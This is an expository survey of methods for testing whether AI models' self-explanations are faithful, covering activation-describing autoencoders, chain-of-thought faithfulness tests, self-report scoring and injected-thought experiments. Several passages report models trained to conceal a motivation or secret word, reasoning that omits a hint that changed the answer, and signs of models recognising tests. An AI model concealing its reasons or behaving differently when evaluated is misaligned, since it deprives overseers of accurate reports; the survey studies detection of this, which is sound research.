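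Defenders can point to experiments that edit the text. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the verbalizer's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit and its rhymes to a mouse and matching rhymes, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added a scaled-up version of the difference between the two outputs to the model's state. The model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to its state did.

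Šekrst and Geld reply that these experiments show the edited words pick out states that affect the output. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour, and they are right that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a false description that picked out the same state. Denamganaï's geometry also shows how an edit can steer the model but hardly affect the score, because the score measures only how far the reconstruction is from the activation and ignores the direction of the error, which steering uses.

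Šekrst and Geld propose a better test. The scorer edits the part of the description about what the state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, that part remains unverified. If it changes, the scorer adds the difference to the model's state and checks whether the model's behavior matches the edited description.

Another defence is that the descriptions help people find things out. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and had an AI auditor try to discover it. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without one. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. By describing the difference between each model's activations and the original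 model's, they recovered the word in most cases. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from the verbalizer's descriptions than from the writer's essay.

These successes mostly concern what a state contains, and the evidence is weaker for claims about what it does. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They also cite work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders gave no help beyond the transcript alone in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

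The dispute matters most when no one can check the claim independently. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's activations indicated awareness of being tested for 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but for less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The measure generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state differs between tests and ordinary use, but object that a state representing only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. "The model believes this is a test" and "the model has noticed artificial wording" could both be true, but the second could be true without the first. Artificially worded prompts that are obviously not tests, such as a child's made-up riddle, would help distinguish these explanations.

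## One chain of thought, several faithfulness verdicts

A chain of thought can both explain a model's answer and help cause it, because the model takes that text as input when it produces the answer. A natural language autoencoder's description of a model is not fed back to the model in this way. Researchers have several tests of whether a chain of thought is faithful, and these often give conflicting results for the same text.

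Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of the country where Jean Sibelius was born, and offers (A) Oslo, (B) Helsinki, (C) Stockholm and (D) Copenhagen. She adds a hint: "A professor thinks the answer is B." The model writes, "Sibelius was born in Finland. The capital of Finland is Helsinki. The answer is B." The derivation is valid, and it leaves out the professor. Suppose also that the hint alone or the derivation alone would have led this model to B, and that it follows the professor whenever the two conflict. Four common tests could then give these verdicts:

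| Test | Result | Verdict | Question it really answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the hint in the text | The professor is missing | Unfaithful | Does the model report a planted cue? |
| Cut the text short | The answer stays B | Unfaithful | Did the answer need the rest of the text? |
| Make the model forget the fact behind a step, then ask without the hint | The answer changes | Faithful | Does the answer depend on knowledge that the text expresses? |
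| Have a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions without hints | The predictions are right | Faithful | Does the text show how the model handles similar questions? |

### Looking for the hint

In the hint test, researchers ask each question with and without a hint. If the hint moves the model to the hinted answer, they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that models rarely mentioned the cues that had changed their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

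A scorer who checked only for a mention of the professor would fail the Sibelius text. The published versions of the test would not score it, because they count only answers that the hint changed, and this model would have chosen B without the hint. They therefore leave out cases in which the hint and the derivation were each enough to produce the answer.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three classifiers judged the same 10,276 texts, all from cases where a hint had moved a model to a wrong answer. A search for 38 word patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of three judge models raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, accepted only 69.7 per cent.

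The gap was widest for hints in which somebody such as a professor suggests the answer. The search with the panel accepted 97.3 per cent of these texts, and Sonnet accepted 53.9 per cent. The panel method accepted 883 texts that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted 2 that the panel method rejected. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other.

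In a typical disputed chain of thought, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the problem and reports that it also arrives at B. Young considers both verdicts on such a text defensible. For the Sibelius question, such an account would be the most complete one because it names both causes, yet the stricter judge might well fail it. That judge has a better case in Young's data, because the models there had not given the hinted answer until they saw the hint, so it is doubtful that they reached it independently.

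### Cutting the text short

Tamera Lanham and colleagues published a set of tests in 2023 that alter the chain of thought itself. The simplest, called early answering, cuts the text off partway and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer changes, the text counts as faithful, because the missing part evidently mattered. Two other tests replace the whole text with dots or insert a mistake. A fourth rewords the text, and the answer should stay the same if the text is faithful.

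If the researcher cuts the Sibelius text after its first sentence, the model can still get B from the professor's hint. The text then fails the faithfulness test, although its derivation would have been enough to reach B without the hint. Even if the researcher also removes the hint, the model may still answer B, since it can recall Finland's capital without writing it down.

Repetition inside a text has the same effect. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and showed the models each sentence alone. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed 0.1 per cent of its answers, and a single sentence was enough to reach the same answer 98.2 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 88.3 and 1.6 per cent.

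Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning decorative. But in their example, a review that reads "very, very slow", most of the model's five steps restate the same complaint, so deleting one would not change the answer even if the model relied on all five. Their experiment with artificial tasks supports redundancy as the explanation. In three of the models whose reasoning they call decorative, deleting a step changed 3 to 18 per cent of answers when a text contained a single cue, and 28 to 35 per cent when cues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and condemns the acting.

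A chain of thought can also be necessary as a whole even when no single step is. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96 per cent when it could reason first. Deleting a single step changed only 1.4 per cent of its answers.

### Making the model forget

Deleting a sentence from the text does not delete the fact from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model's weights. They split a text into sentences and, for each one separately, train a copy of the model to find that sentence less likely. They aim the training at words that carry content, such as nouns and numbers, so that the copy forgets the fact and keeps its ability to reason in writing. The copy then answers the question directly, without a chain of thought.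 The text counts as faithful if

answer after forgetting step i ≠ original answer, for at least one step i

To check that the training had not simply damaged the model, they asked each copy 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, about 95 to 99 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

Across four small models and four datasets, forgetting a step changed the answer for 22 to 71 per cent of the texts. Inserting a mistake changed it for 16 to 65 per cent, and the two rates did not rise and fall together. For Llama-3-8B on a science question dataset, forgetting a step changed the answer in 40 per cent of cases and inserting a mistake in 16 per cent. Mistakes had the larger effect for Phi-3 on questions that need several steps of general knowledge, changing the answer in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for forgetting.

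Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have failed to forget, it may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the text may be unfaithful. Longer texts also have more chances to pass, because one changed answer is enough.

In the Sibelius case, the verdict depends on whether the hint is still there. A model that has forgotten where Sibelius was born still chooses B if it has the hint, so the text fails. If the hint is removed first, the model can no longer work out the answer, and the text passes. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause allows a similar step when two bricks hit a window: one brick can be removed before testing whether the other broke the window.

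### Predicting answers to altered questions

A fourth test treats the text like a feature label on Neuronpedia, as something that should help a reader predict. The reader, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question and the text, and then predicts the model's answers to altered questions:

score = correct predictions ÷ altered questions

Basu and Chakraborty report that Hase and Potts turned this test into a training method in 2026 by rewarding a model for reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answers.

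A reader of the Sibelius text would expect the model to find the composer's country and name its capital:

| Altered question | Prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sibelius, no hint | Helsinki | Helsinki |
| Edvard Grieg, no hint | Oslo | Oslo |
| Sibelius, and the professor suggests Stockholm | Helsinki | Stockholm |
| Grieg, and the professor suggests Helsinki | Oslo | Helsinki |

The text scores 2 out of 2 on the questions without hints and 0 out of 2 on the questions with hints. The choice of altered questions therefore determines the verdict, much as the choice of inactive excerpts determines whether a feature gets a broad or a narrow label.

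### The same models under different tests

Test results for real models differ as much as those in the made-up case. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For Llama 2 7B on the e-SNLI sentence pairs, the share of chains of thought judged faithful was 1 per cent under the hint test, 47 per cent under rewording, 53 per cent under early answering and 58 per cent under inserted mistakes.

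GPT-2's results on the same task show one source of the conflict. It scored 100 per cent under the hint test and rewording, and 0 per cent under early answering, dots and inserted mistakes. GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in its input, so it passes tests where the answer must stay the same and fails tests where the answer must change.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and that none examines the model's inner workings. Their own measure, which they also class as a self-consistency measure, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

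Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave other tests to texts that had failed the hint test. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80 per cent of texts had failed, whichever type of hint was used. Replacing the failed texts with dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, with rates of up to 60 per cent. Of the failed texts from Llama-3.2-3B that the forgetting test could score, at least half passed it. Gemma-3-4B did better with dots and worse with forgetting.

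Both tests left the hint in the question, so if the answer still changed, the hint alone was not enough to produce the original answer. The hint was also necessary, since the model had answered differently without it. These texts resemble Hanson's road accident more than the Sibelius case, because the answer needed both the hint and the reasoning, and the text mentioned only one of them.

### Human labels as a standard

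One way to resolve disagreements between the tests is to compare them with human judgements. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models answering questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. Two experts labelled each one faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs that the model had chosen its answer first and justified it afterwards, and for gaps or contradictions in the reasoning. Their final agreement was high (kappa between 0.81 and 0.97), but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle.

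The labels did not simply follow whether the answer was right, since 185 of the 790 texts with right answers were labeled unfaithful and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers were labeled faithful.

Shen and colleagues then used the labels to score eleven automatic detectors. F1, their main measure, combines precision, the share of flagged texts that were unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful texts that the detector flagged:

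F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, a judge model that read the whole text scored 77.7, compared with 48.6 for early answering, 47.9 for inserting mistakes and 35.4 for random guessing. Judge models usually did best, but on biology questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same judge scored 42.5 and deleting steps scored 66.7.

These results are weak evidence that judge models detect faithfulness better than the other tests. The experts who labeled the explanations saw the texts but not the models' internal states. The published prompt for the judge models defines unfaithfulness in nearly the same terms as the experts' instructions, so the judges applied nearly the same criteria to the same texts. A test that changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes measures something else, and may disagree with the experts' labels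 even when it works properly.

One published example shows how uncertain the labels can be. When asked what "coma" originally stood for, the model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it did not stand for anything. The experts labelled this unfaithful because, in their view, the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows, since a word with a Greek root is not an abbreviation. The tidy Sibelius text, by contrast, would probably get a "faithful" label.

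### Training for one test and measuring the others

If the tests measured one property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the rest. Sun's thesis describes an experiment called FaithMATE that checks this. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and ran six tests on the trained model: the four that damage the text, the forgetting test, and Parcalabescu and Frank's measure. They used two datasets and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

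| Trained on | Measured on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One way of damaging the text | Another way of damaging the text | 96 of 144 |
| Damaging the text | Forgetting | 40 of 48 |
| Forgetting | Damaging the text, and Parcalabescu and Frank's measure | 47 of 55 |

The improvements were usually small. They averaged 0.013 across all the tests when models imitated good texts and 0.020 when models learned preferences, and most of the tests are scored from −1 to 1.

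Some goals conflicted. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 comparisons, likely because that training rewards answers that change when the text changes, while the rewording score rewards answers that stay the same.

Different texts also improved on different tests. For one model, the researchers listed the 20 texts that gained most on each test. The list for forgetting shared only one to three texts with each list for the four ways of damaging the text.

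A higher score did not always mean better reasoning. One question asked which wheel would stop a car soonest. Before training, the model argued for dry brake pads and then chose wet ones. After training, it chose wet ones again, but its physics was worse, as it claimed that water acts as a bonding agent. Its score for early answering rose from 0.19 to 0.92 because the argument now matched the answer, and the new text may be more faithful.

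FaithMATE left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. The experiment therefore cannot show whether training on the other tests makes models more likely to acknowledge hints.

### One property or several?

On one reading, faithfulness is a single property and the tests are noisy measures of it. The tests are certainly noisy. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the existing tests, the results varied considerably because the models wrote a new explanation each time. Only 36 per cent of the texts that Zaman and Srivastava's judge model flagged as containing a hint did contain one, and the judge flagged only 31 per cent of the texts that did. Their main results still held when they kept only texts without any of the hint's words. FaithMATE's mostly positive results also suggest that the tests have something in common.

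On the other reading, faithfulness is several properties. Young calls it a family of constructs, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides it into three: whether the text is sufficient for the answer, whether it is complete, and whether the answer needs it. Young found 883 disagreements in one direction and 2 in the other, which does not look like random error, since random errors should fall about equally on both sides. How researchers calculate a score seems to matter less than what they change. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same change to a text correlated with one another at 0.67 or higher.

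The Sibelius case favours the second reading most clearly, because the four tests disagree there even without measurement error. Averaging them would give the text a score of one half, from which a reader couldn't learn that the model used the derivation or that the text didn't mention the professor. Reporting each result with the question it answers is more informative.

Even so, a test may not measure the property it is named for. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, one measure of whether the answer needs the chain of thought ranked two models in the opposite order from what the researchers expected. Surprising results like this can't all be treated as evidence of a new property, because then no test could ever be found wrong.

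Researchers could help settle the matter with small models whose reasoning routes are known, training some to use either of two cues and others to require both. Bayat Makou and colleagues did something similar when they built networks with two routes to check their circuit tests. Noise would be the better explanation if the tests then disagreed at random, but if the disagreements depended on whether a model needed one cue or both, the tests would be measuring different things.

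### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful texts from incomplete ones. A chain of thought compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out.

They offer two kinds of evidence. First, they sampled 128 texts per question and estimated how often at least one of k texts would mention the hint:

faithful@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

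Here n is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint even when the text omits it. But the measure can never fall as k grows, and a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13 per cent of its texts would also reach about 0.9 at k = 16. Drawing more samples also doesn't make the text that somebody is reading any more complete.

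The second kind of evidence is better. They took texts written under a hint that did not mention it, and attached them to the question without the hint:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | text written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | text written without it)

For the professor's hint, this effect was reliably different from zero in all three smaller models, so the texts carried part of the hint's influence. However, a model could write an argument in order to reach the professor's answer, and that argument could then influence its answer. The text would be a cause of the answer but would still leave out why the model had argued that way.

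For the Sibelius question, the text is incomplete but not unfaithful. Everything in it is true, and the derivation it gives was enough to reach the answer. It would become unfaithful if the model added that it would have chosen Helsinki whatever the professor thought, because this model follows the professor when they disagree. The original text would also be unfaithful if it came from a model that had used only the hint.

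Precision and coverage, the two numbers that help in scoring a set of feature labels, separate these cases. Precision is now the share of the text's claims about its reasons that are true, and coverage is the share of the causes at work that it names:

| Text | Causes at work | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation only | Hint and derivation | 1 | ½ |
| Derivation, and the professor's suggestion | Hint and derivation | 1 | 1 |
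| Derivation, and a denial that the professor mattered | Hint and derivation | ½ | ½ |
| Derivation only | Hint only | 0 | 0 |

Omission is more serious in the cases that the published hint tests count, where the model gave one answer without the hint and another with it. If someone asks why the model switched, the correct explanation is the hint, and a text that leaves it out does not answer the question, however much its reasoning contributed to the model's answer. The need for compression is also a weak reason for leaving out the professor, whom the model could have mentioned in five words.

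Researchers can calculate coverage only when they know the causes, usually because they planted them. For an ordinary question nobody has a full list of causes, so a chain of thought can pass every available test and still omit something that would have been enough to produce the answer.

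## How a model says it adds two numbers: scoring self-reports

Researchers can check what a model says about its own reasoning if they have traced the computation behind its answer. The best-known case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the paper for general readers. The model correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

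The trace shows two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates a feature for sums near 92. (These labels are rough, so 36 and 60 don't add up to exactly 92.) The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. No step in the trace carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column.

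### Did it carry the one?

Claude's reply is correct as instructions for adding 36 and 59. But the researchers had asked how Claude got its answer, which is a question about one particular run. The part of the reply about the ones is roughly right, because one path did combine the 6 and the 9, but the part about carrying doesn't match the trace.

Someone could defend the reply as a looser description of the same process, but on that reading it reveals nothing about Claude. Any system that adds correctly has to let the ones affect the tens somehow, since 36 + 59 is in the nineties but 31 + 53 is in the eighties. In Claude, the size estimate does this. If that counts as carrying, then every system that adds correctly carries, including a pocket calculator.

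If "carrying" instead means a particular step, the reply and the trace conflict, and an experiment could test which is right. Suppose a researcher replaces the signal for "6 plus 9" with one for "1 plus 3" and leaves the size estimate unchanged. If Claude carries, the answer should drop to 84, because there is no longer a 1 to carry. If it uses two paths, it should pick the number ending in 4 that is closest to 92, which is 94. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with a prompt about a journal's publication year. They replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", and the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the feature controls the last digit, but it doesn't show whether Claude carries, because 15 and 18 both carry a 1.

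Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) changed the units digit inside models in ways that should produce a carry, and checked whether the tens digit rose. It concluded that each digit has a largely independent circuit and that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry, so such a model might be nearly right to say it carried the one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also describes addition in terms of carries, and treats a digit that is one too low as a lost carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating the helix. A point on a helix has an angle and a height, so this account might be compatible with separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum.

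Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so Claude may have a carrying step that the trace missed. Even if it does, its reply might be right only by luck. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums in its head without such help. If so, it would probably say it carried the one whatever method it used.

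### Training a model to explain itself

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn to give more accurate reports. The researchers asked three kinds of questions about a target model, used an existing interpretability method to answer each, and trained "explainer" models to produce those answers.

| Question | Source of the target answer | Example |
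|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | Its label on Neuronpedia | "City names", for a feature active on "Tokyo" and "Paris" |
| What happens if an activation is replaced? | Replacing it and rerunning the model | An activation from "Rome is the capital of" changes "France" to "Italy" |
| What happens if part of the prompt is removed? | Removing it and rerunning the model | Without "Hint: B", the answer changes from B to C |

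For features, a judge model compared each explanation with the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator tested how well the explanation predicted the feature's activations. For the other two questions, an exact match required the explainer to predict both whether the output would change and what it would be.

In the results below, a model "explains itself" when a trained copy of it explains the original. All scores are out of 100.

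| Task | Target model | Explains itself | Explained by another model | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features (judge's score) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Replacing activations (exact match) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Removing hints (exact match) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

Llama also learned to describe its own features faster than Qwen did. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score from the judge, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

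Li and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. But on the feature task, how similar the explainer is to the target seems to matter more than whether they are the same model. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0, about the same as the target itself. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 at explaining it, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. A much larger Llama model improved from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate the target's activations into the larger model's format. Much of a model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come from reading activations in a familiar format.

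The hint task is better evidence, because the explainers saw only text and had nothing to translate. But a copy of Qwen could succeed by working out what it would answer without the hint, which doesn't require it to observe its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the same objection to an earlier study in which models predicted their own behaviour.

### When one method writes the answer sheet

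Each target answer comes from a single interpretability method, so the judge may reject a correct explanation that uses different terms. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature explanations that the judge had scored zero. Only about 27 per cent were clear mistakes by the explainer. In 43.5 per cent of cases the Neuronpedia label was poor, and in 11 per cent the judge was wrong. The remaining 18 per cent or so involved features that are active too rarely to describe easily.

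One of these features responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labeled it as responding to technical computing terms. The explainer correctly wrote that it responds to comparisons and contrasts, but scored zero.

The simulator doesn't compare explanations with labels, so it can give credit in such cases. On average, it scored the trained Llama's explanations slightly higher than the reference labels from Neuronpedia, 45.1 to 43.3. But the simulator tests only what activates a feature, so, like the judge, it could give a low score to a correct report of the feature's effects.

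The other two tasks have more reliable answers, because anyone can check them by rerunning the model. However, they only test whether an explainer can predict what would happen, not whether it can say why. If an explainer replied that the replaced activation stores which country a city is in, it might be right, but its reply would not exactly match "changes to Italy".

### Checking a report against behaviour

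Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring a report by whether the model behaves as the report implies. Their consistency function, φ, is 0 when the report and the behaviour agree and −1 when they don't. They also propose using it in training, for example by maximising

ordinary training objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. This score needs no reference explanation, so two reports in different words can both get full marks.

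In one of their examples, a chain of thought names a deciding factor, and researchers change that factor to check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a bank replaces the lending program with a language model that applies the same limits, £20,000 for income and £10,000 for debts. The model refuses a man who earns £15,000 and owes £4,000, and reports that his income was the deciding factor. When the researchers raise his income to £30,000, the model approves him, so φ is 0.

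The model then refuses the applicant who earns £15,000 and owes £14,000, and gives the same reason. Because her debts are also too high, raising her income changes nothing and the report gets −1, although her income alone was enough for a refusal. Testing more versions of her application gives a fuller picture:

| Income | Debts | Model's decision | Prediction from "her income decided it" | Prediction from "either problem was enough" |
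|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | £14,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| £30,000 | £14,000 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| £15,000 | £4,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| £30,000 | £4,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The report about income is right in three rows out of four, and the fuller report is right in all of them. Whether the income report should lose marks depends on what "decided it" means. If it means that she would have got the loan with a higher income, the report is false. The report is true if the phrase means only that her income alone was enough for a refusal, but then the researchers should have tested it by reducing her debts and leaving her income unchanged. They need to work out what a report predicts before they change any inputs.

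Claude's claim to have carried the one would pass any check based only on its answers, because every correct method of addition gives the same sums. Its mistakes might not reveal the method either, since it would answer 85 if it forgot to carry or if it used two paths and its size estimate fell below 90. Pres and colleagues also allow researchers to compare reports with the effects of changing a model's activations, which could distinguish the two methods.

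Training a model to be consistent raises another problem, because the model can become consistent by changing its behaviour instead of its report. Pres and colleagues see uses for both kinds of change. But if the bank's model learned to ignore debts, its statement that only income matters would become true of the retrained model and still be false of its earlier refusals. A model could also learn to give reports too vague to contradict, such as "I considered all the relevant information". Pres and colleagues recognise that training can lead to unhelpful solutions that satisfy φ, and they recommend combining it with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers.

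### Preferences that researchers planted

Researchers can avoid disputes about the right answer by planting the fact that the model has to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Prometheus choosing a hotel. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, which the model never saw. The right choice was the option with the higher total of

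weight × (value − lowest possible value) ÷ (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

over the five attributes. For example, suppose Prometheus gives noise a weight of −100 and room size a weight of 50, and the other attributes are equal. A hotel with the most noise and the largest rooms scores −50 on these two attributes, and one with the least noise and the smallest rooms scores 0, so the model should choose the quieter hotel.

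The researchers then used the model's choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked it to state its weights as numbers. Because the planted weights were random, the model couldn't work them out from common sense. Apart from the scale of the weights, there was also essentially only one right answer. Scale didn't matter because doubling every weight would change neither the choices nor the score, which was a correlation.

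After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well but described its choices poorly. The weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well but never became good at reporting, and two of them gave reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

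Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether accurate reports are grounded, meaning that they come from the process they describe. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of weights averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

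The scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't reliably classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", one that reports the right weights through a process unconnected to its choices. Such a model would get full marks if it were scored on accuracy alone.

Other researchers plant whole behaviours by fine-tuning a model, then train an add-on that makes the model describe them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) did this but left open whether the result counts as introspection in the strict sense. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) detected the hidden behaviour in all seven of their test settings, while the earlier method missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. The planted behaviour is a reliable reference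 only if fine-tuning taught the model nothing else. Kutsyk and Zieliński mention a model that became misaligned far more broadly than its training data suggested. A scorer who knew only what the researchers had planted might mark a true report of the wider problem as made up.

### Injected thoughts

In another kind of experiment, researchers plant a temporary state in the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked what they noticed. To make a thought about bread, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified it before mentioning the word in any other way.

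Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models produced no false positives. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its successes.

Singh and colleagues point out that "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are both true in every injection trial. Lindsey's main test can't show which of these a model has detected, so the researchers added trials in which only the prompt was strange. Some prompts, for example, told the model that it was obsessed with a certain word. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected injections with few false alarms, but they also called many of the strange prompts injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither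 model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

This weakens the case for introspection in those two models, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often both repeat a sentence accurately and name an unrelated word injected while they read it. So they don't simply mistake injected thoughts for text.

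Naming the right concept is stronger evidence than detecting that something is odd, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades the two separately. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models' answers contained information about which concept researchers had injected earlier. It acknowledges that there may be a simpler explanation, that the model detects an anomaly and the injected concept persists and influences its answer.

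*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' internal states in some runs, left them alone in others, and asked each time whether anything had changed. The score was AUC, on which either guessing or always saying yes gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored about 0.5007. They may have done worse than Claude because they are smaller, but Ferrara also used different kinds of intervention.

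In the two models Ferrara examined most closely, a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether there had been an intervention, with accuracies of 95.8 and 75.0 per cent. A model trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident after an intervention, and its confidence alone scored 0.647. A scorer who read only its answers would conclude that the intervention had not affected its report.

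Accurate reports can also come from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models rated how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted, such as that Paris is the capital of France when the prompt claimed it was Rome. The researchers had measured this strength from the models' internal states and sorted it into three levels. Llama 3-70B chose the right level 46 per cent of the time, and Gemma 3-27B 48 per cent. Simple classifiers given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. The models may have relied on similar clues, such as how common the names are.

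### Which reports can anyone check?

| Report | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "Noise mattered more to me than price" | Estimate the weights from many choices |
| "Your hint changed my answer" | Ask again without the hint |
| "Someone injected a thought about bread" | Consult the experimenter's record, and add trials with strange prompts |
| "I carried the one" | Trace the computation, then change one part of it |
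| "The thought felt intense" | No established test |

The first three reports concern things a researcher can set or vary, so a scorer can mark them without a model answer. The report about carrying is harder to mark because the result depends on how complete the trace is and how strictly the scorer defines "carrying".

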